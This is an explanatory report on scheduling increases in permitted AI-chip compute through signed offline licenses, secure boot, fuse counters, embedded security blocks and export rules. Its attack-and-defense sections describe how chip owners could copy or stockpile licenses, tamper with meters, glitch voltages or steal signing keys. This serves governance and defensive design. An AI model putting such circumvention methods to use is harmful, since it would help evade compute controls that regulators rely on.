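# Scheduled expansion of permitted compute through chip licensing and unlock mechanisms

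## What a scheduled compute unlock is

A scheduled compute unlock is an increase in what an AI chip is permitted to do that takes effect on a date fixed in advance. The buyer receives chips that run at only part of their capacity or can do only some kinds of work. The rest is unlocked in steps on known dates, without a new decision by anyone who would profit from waiting. Judging by public sources, no such scheme is in force, and no published design for one has come to light. Researchers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that report on or limit how people use the chip. Nearly all of these proposals aim to restrict chips. The idea of using them to release capacity on a timetable is an inference from those designs, and their designers did not suggest it.

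The chips in question are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. "Compute" means the amount of calculation they supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. It also explains why a government that wants to set limits would look to chips first. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and share them worldwide, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, and a handful of companies design and fabricate nearly all the advanced ones.

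For example, a country or company (the holder) might receive 10,000 locked chips, capped at 25% of capacity. The cap would rise to 50% after 12 months, 75% after 24 and 100% after 36.

| Months since delivery | Cap | Usable capacity, in full chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 12 to 24 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 24 to 36 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 36 onward | 100% | 10,000 |

Over the first three years, the holder gets 15,000 chip-years of work, half of what the same chips would do without a lock. If every unlock step came a year late, it would get 10,000. A counterpart who stalls for a year can therefore deprive the holder of a third of its compute over the period without formally cancelling anything.

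### How it differs from ordinary chip licensing

Under ordinary chip licensing, by contrast, a chip stops working unless somebody keeps approving it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on each data center AI chip that would check for a license key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and without a current key the module would block the chip from operating. CNAS compared this to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and noted that some firms already sell hardware on such terms. This is attractive for export control because if a smuggler diverts a chip, the issuer (whoever holds the private key that signs licenses) can let the chip's license expire.

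An offline license does the same thing without a network connection. It is a signed file that permits a set amount of work. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a chip that uses up its license as it runs, then throttles or turns off. O'Gara and colleagues treat such licensing as a future option, to be used if the risks from AI warrant it or when dealing with less trusted actors.

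In either form the issuer decides again and again, and silence counts as a refusal. Under ordinary licensing, the holder in the example would have to go back to the issuer before month 12, and the issuer could keep it at 25%, or shut it down, by doing nothing. A scheduled unlock moves the decision to the start. The issuer agrees to all the steps at delivery, and later inaction should not be enough to stop them. (Whether a chip that receives no message at all should stay locked or come open is a separate design choice.)

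Some published ideas are close to a scheduled unlock but don't amount to one. The second CNAS paper includes a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, with "flexible technical parameters updateable by the exporter". The exporter could raise such a cap over time, but it would choose when, and could presumably lower the cap again. The first CNAS report recommends "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise chip firms better access to foreign markets if they built in certain security features. This ties secure hardware to future access, but it is only a promise, and the government makes it to American chip firms, so the foreign buyer is not a party to it.

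### Signatures, firmware and secure boot

The lock relies on fairly ordinary computer security techniques, including digital signatures. The issuer generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. A signing algorithm uses the private key and a file to produce a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computing.

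A chip can recognise a genuine license offline because it carries the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to forge one. In the example, the license might state that these 10,000 chips may run at 50% of capacity from month 12. The holder can read and copy the file, but if it changes "50" to "100", the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects the file.

The chip's firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls it, carries out that check. The chipmaker (the company that designs and sells the chip, such as Nvidia) can update this firmware. A holder who could load its own firmware could leave out the check, which secure boot is designed to prevent. When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that was permanently fixed in the silicon at the factory. This program checks the signature on the next piece of firmware against a public key that is also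 permanently stored on the chip, and runs that firmware only if the signature is valid. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way.

CNAS points out that similar mechanisms already keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, that Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and that products from AMD, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that licensing would need. A scheduled unlock still depends on whoever can sign new firmware, because that party can change what the chip accepts as a valid license, even for a holder who already has a valid license for month 12.

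### Why a written schedule may not be enough

A state that accepts limits now in return for more compute later must keep its half of the bargain first. When the other side's turn comes, it already has what it wanted. It may also be ahead by then, and each month of delay would help it stay ahead. A new government may have taken office. The other side could also easily raise security objections to the next step, whether or not they were sincere. Economists call this a commitment problem. It hurts both sides, because a state that expects the later steps to slip will discount them and may refuse the limits altogether. The side that would gain from delay can therefore have good reason to want an arrangement that prevents it from delaying.

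O'Gara and colleagues argue that being able to enforce limits on chips would make states more confident of mutual compliance, and so more willing to cooperate. Their argument is about compliance with restrictions. By extension, hardware might also give a state confidence that a restriction will end on schedule.

A cheaper remedy would be to write the schedule into law, and the United States recently tried something close to that. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion rule. BIS (2025) set the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a standard data center AI chip of the time, rates at about 15,800 TPP, so the limits can be roughly converted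 into numbers of chips.

By default, BIS would approve license applications for 18 close partners of the United States and deny them for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most countries fell in between, and each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would by default approve applications up to that total and deny them beyond it. A country that gave the US government suitable assurances could get up to twice that allocation.

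Companies could also apply for their own allocation in a given country, with a ceiling that rose on a fixed schedule. The ceiling was 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s). It rose by 316.5 million a quarter until early 2026 and by 791.25 million a quarter after that, reaching 5.064 billion for 2027 (about 320,000 H100s), an eightfold rise in two years. The regulation listed the ceiling for each period, and the ceilings applied to a company's whole installed base, so a company could see well in advance how large its data centers might lawfully become.

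The commitment was partial even on paper. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of answers for exporters, BIS presented a "three-year roadmap" to give industry predictability, but declined to name allocations for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. This tension goes back to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, quoted in the preamble to the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The act requires BIS's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and also to have "the flexibility to be adapted", so the agency can hardly promise a fixed timetable.

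The timetable lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, told enforcement officials not to apply it, and promised a replacement "in the future" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department sent a draft replacement to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

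On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement of the Diffusion rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect, a year after BIS had stopped applying it. BIS did not formally rescind it until mid-November 2026, when it issued a new rule.

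The withdrawal removed caps that many of the affected governments had never wanted. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the European Commission welcoming it, as well as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had told the Senate that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American supply. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether a powerful state would be tempted to delay compute it had promised to weaker ones, but it is fairly good evidence about how durable such a promise is. A new administration set aside a detailed, published, three-year schedule with a press release, and a company that had planned around the 2027 figure had no way to enforce it. A treaty would probably be harder to drop, but states can also leave treaties, or delay while remaining in them.

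### Locked chips and promised shipments

A plain supply agreement could provide the same usable capacity as the running example on every date by delivering 2,500 unlocked chips now and 2,500 more at months 12, 24 and 36. But for the month-12 shipment, a foundry must still fabricate the chips, the chipmaker must set them aside for this customer, the exporting government must permit the sale, and a carrier must deliver them. Any of these parties can stop the increase by failing to act. With locked chips, all of these steps are complete on the first day. Only a small signed file is still needed, and the holder could already have it. An opponent who wants to block the increase must then take action, such as pushing out hostile firmware or banning the chips' use, which other states will find easier to notice and blame than a failure to send a shipment.

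Governments also tend to be less strict about chips that have already been sold. FDD (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors tighter controls, describes Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026 on sales of high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. The guidance required a license for new sales but let firms keep using the components they had already bought.

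The November 2026 rule shows that this leniency has limits. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule governs how companies may use advanced chips after export, and it applies to data center operators outside the United States. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the rule's new license requirement applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP of access, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. An unlock determines only what a chip can do, so the law may still restrict how its owner uses it. This gap is serious for a commercial data center that depends on American suppliers, and less so for a state with the chips on its own soil.

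Locked chips also shift risk onto the supplier. A supplier who has second thoughts in month 18 of the supply agreement has delivered 5,000 chips and can withhold the rest. With locked chips, the holder has all 10,000 from the start and gains full capacity up to three years early if its engineers defeat the lock. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features generally do not stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately. It suggests that chips that only show evidence of tampering might be enough where inspectors can visit.

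The holder pays to buy and house 10,000 chips while it can use only a quarter of them, and the rest age while they sit idle. If the schedule breaks down, the holder has already paid for chips it can't use, whereas a customer whose shipments stop can spend the remaining budget elsewhere. Payment in instalments, due as each step opens, would shift some of that loss to the seller and give the seller a reason to want each step to happen on time.

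## How an offline chip license works

The offline license goes back to two reports published ten days apart in January 2024. One, from CNAS, proposed a security module that would block any chip without a current key. CNAS also suggested a weaker version that could come sooner, a firmware update that would tie each chip's operation to the terms of its export license. The update would go to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. On 18 January the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, is about exempting chips from two categories of US export control, so RAND was looking, at least in part, for a way to sell chips that the rules would otherwise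 block.

RAND divided a licensing system into three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues later summarized. A license sets how much work a chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the license runs out. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips in RAND's design would then drop to 1% of normal performance. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their Intel chips.

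In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024), AI hardware researcher James Petrie tried to specify one licensing system in detail, which neither report had attempted. He described the simplest version he could and called it a "somewhat opinionated best guess". He wanted a system that a chipmaker could deliver within a year, ideally by updating chips it had already sold, and that would give approved owners little trouble.

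### The license and the checks

A license in Petrie's design is a small signed file with three fields. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that increases with each new license for that chip. The last field is the number of clock cycles the license permits. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. His sample license permits 10¹⁵ cycles.

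After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its own storage for a license.
2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a reasonable number, and that the signature fits the issuer's public key.
3. If no license passes, it sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until it has one.
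4. If a license passes, it records the license ID as used and then adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
5. It counts the allowance down as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

In step 4, the chip writes the record before adding the cycles because otherwise it could start work even if its owner had found a way to prevent the record from being written. Petrie suggests storing several licenses on the chip so that work doesn't stop each time one runs out. Because of the check on the license ID, the chip accepts licenses only in ascending order, so once it has used number 8 it will no longer accept number 7.

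Chips can be licensed without a network connection. The owner of an isolated data center could collect its chips' device IDs, send them to the issuer (by email, in the simplest case) and copy the licenses it receives onto the machines. Each chip's firmware contains the issuer's public key, so the chipmaker could replace the key.

Petrie's license permits a certain amount of work and contains no date, so a scheduled unlock would need to add a date or a substitute for one.

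### What the meter counts

Besides clock cycles, a meter could count other measures of use, and RAND's suggestions include elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data a chip moves to and from memory. The choice affects which kinds of work a license can limit. According to O'Gara and colleagues, counting floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) would detect high-accuracy matrix multiplication, while counting traffic between chips would detect training spread across many chips. Energy and clock cycles only show how heavily someone is using the chip.

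Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so he didn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. A chip also probably has several clocks, which firmware could compare to detect tampering.

But cycles are a rough measure of work. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the sample license lasts about 590,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. Based on its TPP rating, an H100 can do roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so in that time it could do up to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A chip that is switched on but waiting for data would presumably use up cycles while doing very little.

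*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes to set the limit in floating-point operations instead. It treats licensing as a "controllable pause button" for an international agreement rather than as an export control. A national regulator or treaty body would set a quota for each chip, and could halt large training runs by declining to renew licenses. Quotas in operations would match the units lawmakers already use. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold equals about 17,000 of Petrie's sample licenses, if the chips run at peak speed on 16-bit numbers throughout.

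The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. Ansari reports that RAND thought a chipmaker could adapt these counters and add logic to enforce the license's limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter but also the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

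### Fuses and the size of a license

To reject a license it has already used, a chip needs a record that its owner can't restore to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for it, because the owner could copy its contents and write them back later. Signing the record wouldn't help much, since the old record would also carry a valid signature.

Petrie proposes a license counter that uses fuses, the bits on a chip that can be written once and never reset. Chips with rollback protection already have a counter that can only increase, which holds the lowest firmware version they will run. The license counter would be of the same kind and would use whatever fuse memory is unused, which Petrie guesses might be tens or hundreds of bits.

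In the simplest scheme, each license burns one fuse. A chip running continuously at 1.7 GHz goes through about 5.4 × 10¹⁶ cycles a year, or 54 sample licenses. It would use up 30 spare fuses in seven months and 100 in under two years, but O'Gara and colleagues assume an AI chip lasts around three years. Petrie suggests solving this by making each license larger.

| Cycles per license | Time per license | Licenses a year | 30 fuses last | 100 fuses last |
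|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 54 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days | 20 | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 68 days | 5 or 6 | 5.6 years | 19 years |

The larger a chip's license, the longer the chip can keep running after the issuer decides to stop it. With 10¹⁶ cycles left, it could run for more than two months.

They also make restarts more wasteful. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license, because saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. A restart halfway through an 18-day license wastes nine days of permitted work, and the fuse spent on that license can't be reused. If a chip restarted at random about once a month, it would need roughly 26 of these licenses a year instead of 20, and 100 fuses would last a little under four years.

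An issuer that wants tight control will dislike large licenses for these reasons. The holder in a scheduled unlock would probably prefer them, since the issuer can stall at each renewal.

### What the hardware must provide

Petrie treats two hardware features as essential. One is secure boot with rollback protection, which stops the owner from going back to firmware from before the license check existed. The other is permanent memory that is hard for an attacker to change, which stores the device ID and the record of used licenses. A chip without such memory could instead request fresh approval from the issuer every time it starts. Each request would include random data so that the owner couldn't reuse an old approval.

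He rates three additions as medium importance. Attestation would let the chip prove which firmware versions it can still run and which licenses it has used. Redundant meters would make the count harder to falsify. Tamper-evident packaging would let inspectors see whether anyone had opened the chip.

Nvidia publishes little about the security features of its AI chips. Petrie relies on a product brief for one version of the H100, which states that the chip has secure boot with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Rollback protection requires protected memory to hold the lowest permitted version, so he infers that the H100 has everything he lists as essential. The inference seems fair for the type of memory, but the brief doesn't state how much of it is free, and the number of licenses depends on that. The brief also describes a "CEC device" that checks the firmware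 before it lets the GPU start. This may be a separate component on the circuit board, and if the counter is there too, an attacker might be able to reach it without opening the GPU.

Petrie thought the firmware itself would be fairly easy to write. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, but warned that he lacked details of the chips' architecture. He compared it to the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which were probably harder to build because the chip had to distinguish mining from other work.

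### Attacks and defenses

The most obvious way to cheat is to copy a license. If device IDs are missing or easy to change, a chip owner could use one license on thousands of chips, so each chip needs a unique, permanent ID. If the factory didn't provide one, the firmware could generate a random ID and store it in protected memory.

An owner could also tamper with the meter so that it undercounts. Petrie concedes that this is hard to prevent in general, but proposes comparing several readings and imposing a penalty if they disagree, such as cancelling the rest of the license. The owner could instead run the chip in a way that avoids comparing the meter with the allowance. Tying that comparison to frequent operations that are hard to disable would reduce this risk. Petrie offers no general defense for the halting mechanism, because its weak points would depend on how the chipmaker built it.

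An owner who expects a cutoff can stockpile licenses without any tampering, by requesting and saving them, then using them after the issuer stops signing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the issuer require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before providing more. In a scheduled unlock, the holder would have good reason to want a stockpile, and the arrangement might well be designed to provide one.

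Petrie is mainly concerned with attacks that work cheaply on thousands of chips. In the running example, a holder who unlocks 100 chips by delicate laboratory work gains at most 1% of total capacity. A firmware flaw is more serious because it could unlock all 10,000 at once. Someone who stole the issuer's private key could do the same by signing licenses at will, and Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to make that harder.

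Ansari sorts the likely attackers by resources. Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and license checks, which existing techniques can in principle address. Better-funded groups could attack the hardware of selected chips, for instance by disturbing the voltage during a check. RAND acknowledged that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A state with a semiconductor laboratory could open chips and edit their circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips. Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would be present in the whole production run.

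### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design checks a license in one place, so an attacker has only one check to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would check its own licenses and do a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. When a block's allowance ran out, its part of the chip would stop working and the overall calculation would go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then repeat the work on the next chip.

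He designed this mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks the chips openly.

Each block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, here a random 128-bit number, and the chip passes the nonces from all its blocks to the owner, who sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for each nonce, valid for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds the permitted amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it allows, and stops allowing operations when the allowance reaches zero.

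The nonce replaces the license ID and the fuse. An old license belongs to an old nonce, so the block can reject it without keeping any record, and the number of licenses is no longer limited. This depends on nonces never repeating, which is close to certain at this length. Suppose that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each use two licenses per block every day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion licenses, and a new nonce would have about one chance in 10²⁶ of matching any of them. (Petrie's footnote gives ten times as many licenses on the same assumptions. The slip makes no practical difference.)

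Petrie estimates from transistor counts that 10,000 of the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then contain 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari thinks that this budget "appears tight". Designers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protection against physical attack takes extra area, power and effort. Some of that protection stops attackers from working out a secret key by measuring a chip's power use. Petrie's main design would not need this because it stores only a public key, but it would still need protection against voltage disturbances. Even if the blocks were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of the chip, so the objection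 seems to be more about overhead than about whether the design could work.

Communication could be more of a nuisance. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks per chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes, so the 10,000 chips in the running example would send 1.6 gigabytes per renewal. The issuer would have to send back 100 million signed licenses, one for each block. Operators of isolated data centers may object to any regular outgoing data, because someone could hide stolen information in it.

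The blocks also create new ways for a legitimate owner to lose the use of its chips. A design flaw could stop the chips from working. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, nobody could ever license the chips again. A break in communications would also prevent licensing until it ended, so Petrie recommends licenses that are valid for some days and backup channels such as satellite links.

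The random nonce is a serious obstacle to a scheduled unlock because nobody can sign a license for a number that a block has not yet generated. After every power cut, the holder needs the issuer's cooperation to do any work. Better protection against cheating therefore makes the holder more dependent on the issuer.

Petrie sketches alternatives, which he would mix on the same chip so that no single flaw could unlock everything. One uses no random numbers and instead builds its nonce from the block's ID and a counter stored in antifuses. For this design, 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough for a license every day for five years. Anyone who knows the count can predict the next nonce, so an issuer could in principle sign licenses for this type of block ahead of time.

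### How close the designs are to working

Ansari's 2026 paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without basic research. "Requires R&D" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. These are the ratings that bear on licensing:

| Mechanism | Rating |
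|---|---|
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic licensing, building on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Cryptographic licensing that could withstand determined attackers | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

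Ansari based these ratings on published work, without testing any hardware, and used the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. Petrie's firmware design uses features that chips already have, so it seems to fit the near-term rating, but only for owners who are unlikely to attack the hardware, which rules out a rival state.

Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that chips with such mechanisms would take four years to become widespread after firms develop them. That delay matters a great deal for a regulator who wants to control most of the world's AI chips. A scheduled unlock could begin sooner, because only the chips delivered under the agreement would need the lock.

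No prototype of an offline license for AI chips appears to be public. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest working hardware, a gate between a processor and an accelerator, the part of the chip that does the heavy arithmetic for AI. The gate was built for a different purpose, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. A separate authority approves each job, encrypts it and gives it a sequence number. The gate holds the job until it has checked all of it, and accepts it only if the number is higher than any before. It then marks the approval as used before starting the accelerator.

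El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small system running a language model. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that he had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. He also proved mathematically that the circuit's release logic is correct for every possible input.

The gate's checks are much like those in Petrie's firmware design, but the gate approves individual jobs rather than an amount of work, and it uses a secret key shared with the authority rather than a public key. The results are good evidence that such checks can be small, fast and reliable. But El-Hadedy assumes that only the software is hostile and leaves out physical attacks. He also requires that untrusted software be unable to reset the gate, because a reset erases its key and its record of past jobs. A country holding 10,000 locked chips would control their power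 supply and could take them apart.

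## How a license can be made to grow on fixed dates

An agreement could make a license grow on fixed dates in three ways, all inferred from designs that either hold a chip at one level or switch it off. They differ in who must act on each date for the license holder to get its increase. All three first need a quantity for the schedule to raise.

### What a schedule can raise

One candidate is the work budget, which Petrie's firmware design measures in clock cycles. A chip that runs nonstop at 1.7 GHz goes through about 1.34 × 10¹⁶ cycles in three months, so quarterly licenses for the running example would have these sizes:

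| Months since delivery | Cap | Cycles in each quarterly license |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 25% | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 12 to 24 | 50% | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 24 to 36 | 75% | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 36 onward | 100% | 1.34 × 10¹⁶ |

A budget limits the total amount of work but not its pace. In the first year, the holder could run all 10,000 chips at full speed for about 23 days each quarter. It could also save up four licenses per chip and run them all at full speed for three months, which is long enough for a large training run. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out a similar risk with licenses that count cycles and suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

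A cap on speed avoids this problem. If each chip can run at only a quarter of its normal speed, the same training run takes the whole year. An issuer that mainly cares how soon the holder can train a powerful model would therefore prefer a speed cap. O'Gara and colleagues note that throttling can leave a chip working at a reduced level and can target a single function, such as memory transfers.

A schedule could instead leave every chip at full speed and limit how many can work together, starting at 2,500 and rising to 10,000. The holder could then use all its chips from the first day for work that splits into small pieces, such as answering users' questions, and would have to wait only to train one model across all of them.

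O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit linking. In a "fixed set", the chips in a pod can exchange data at high speed only with each other. Fixed sets suit a schedule poorly, because even replacing a broken chip in one is an open research question. The other way is an adjustable cap, where each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and links with no more than a permitted number. Only a trusted party can change that number, and a treaty could set it. For example, the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines a covered cluster as one with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s.

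Limits on linking chips are harder to enforce than limits on single chips. Petrie and Aarne would encrypt the traffic between chips and give the decryption keys only to permitted partners. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power. But an attacker might need to compromise only a few chips, which could then pass training updates between groups that are supposed to be separate.

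New training methods such as DiLoCo, which trains one model across weakly connected groups of chips, could also weaken such a limit. O'Gara and colleagues worry that as these methods improve, attackers could make do with whatever slow connection remains. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues, however, that a fixed set would directly block the traffic DiLoCo needs. The answer depends on how much data a pod may send out, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

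The last candidate is the size of a single training run. Petrie and Aarne propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or flexHEG, which adds a separate guarantee processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. The guarantee processor would keep a list of how many operations each chip has contributed to the data it holds. When data moved to another chip, the list would go with it, and the receiving processor would keep the higher of the two figures for each chip listed.

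Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if each chip kept only a running sum, the first would add the returned sum of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes.

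A developer could still try to get around the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the partly trained model and feeding it back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest auditing incoming data or delaying it for some months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer aiming for 10²⁷ would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

Work budgets and speed caps are the simplest to enforce because each chip can apply them without information about any other chip. Limits on training runs are probably the hardest. Ansari notes that a guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance would drop if all of a chip's traffic passed through one.

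### Signing a larger license at each date

In the first construction, the issuer publishes the schedule and signs a new license for each chip every quarter. From month 12, the licenses are twice as large. This is ordinary licensing with a published timetable, and it needs no new features on the chip.

If the issuer sends no new license at month 12, whether it stops responding, openly refuses or has a long technical failure, the chips use up their last license and halt. The holder then loses the 25% it already had as well as the increase. If a government abolishes the agency that signs licenses and nobody inherits its private key, the chips never run again.

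A fail-closed chip stays locked when it receives no signal. Petrie chose this design for his off-switch, which he calls a "deadman's switch", because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. In a scheduled unlock, though, the same design benefits whichever side wants to delay, because the chips stay locked if nobody sends anything.

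*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar problem with its basic scheme, in which a small group of states, the approvers, must all sign each new set of rules for AI chips. Each set expires after perhaps three months, and chips without a current set lock down. If talks about the next set failed, every chip under the scheme would stop, and any approver could use that threat to extract concessions. An approver that had secretly defeated the mechanism on its own chips could even disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

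One remedy is to let a majority of approvers, or even a single approver, extend how long the current rules last. In the running example, an extension would keep the holder at 25%, so in a stall it would lose only the increase, not its existing capacity. According to the paper, an approver could secretly sign an extension to escape stricter rules that everyone had agreed on. This is less of a worry in a scheduled unlock, because the old rules are the stricter ones.

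The other remedy is a baseline, a restrictive set of rules that chips fall back to when their current rules expire. The paper compares this to a bill of rights because no later rule could take away what the baseline allows. According to the paper, a baseline would probably be very hard to build into early versions. One that only set a speed, such as 25% of normal, should be easier to build than one that had to recognize different kinds of work.

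One argument for keeping the veto is that, if advanced AI could endanger everyone, its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. An issuer that accepted this argument would want to decide at each date whether to allow the holder more compute, so it probably shouldn't promise a schedule.

Extensions and baselines protect what the holder already has. Neither of them makes the cap rise.

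### Signing every license at the start

In the second construction, the issuer signs all the licenses on the first day and hands them over. Each license has an extra field for a "not before" date, and the chip rejects the license until that date. Five years of quarterly licenses for 10,000 chips come to 200,000 small files. The holder can check every signature on its own computers before it gives up anything in return.

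The chips don't need to hear from the issuer again, so its silence has no effect, and neither does a refusal, because the issuer can't withdraw a signature that the holder already has. The licenses also remain valid if the issuer ceases to exist. (The issuer may still be able to get its way through a firmware update, if it can persuade or compel the chipmaker to sign one.)

Unless the last license is unlimited, the licenses run out after five years and the chips stop, even though the schedule has reached 100%. Replacement chips are a more immediate problem. Each license is tied to one device ID, so a chip that replaces a broken one in year two has no licenses, and the holder has to ask the issuer for more. The two sides could avoid this by choosing spare chips at the start and signing licenses for those too.

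This construction also takes away the issuer's leverage. If the holder breaks its side of the agreement in month 10, the licenses for month 12 will still work. As a compromise, the issuer could sign licenses for the next two years, then add another year's worth every year. If it stopped signing, the holder would still get every increase due in the period already covered. A larger stock of licenses protects the holder against a stall for longer, but it also makes the issuer wait longer for a cutoff to take effect.

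A cautious holder would also want evidence that the chips will accept the later licenses. The issuer could supply a few test chips whose schedule runs a year early. If the test chips failed to reach 50% on their first day, the holder would find out before it had complied with the agreement for a year.

### Writing the schedule into the chip

In the third construction, the firmware contains a table of caps and dates, and the chip applies the cap for the current date, so no license is needed. The chipmaker could also fix the table permanently in the chip's circuits or fuses.

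This design is fail-open, meaning that the chip unlocks if nobody sends it anything. The cap rises whether the issuer is silent, hostile or gone, and there are no files to lose or use up. But the chip also needs a default for when its own clock fails. If a clock failure unlocked the chip, the holder could unlock it by disconnecting the clock's battery. The chip therefore probably has to be fail-closed in this case, staying at its current cap until someone repairs the clock.

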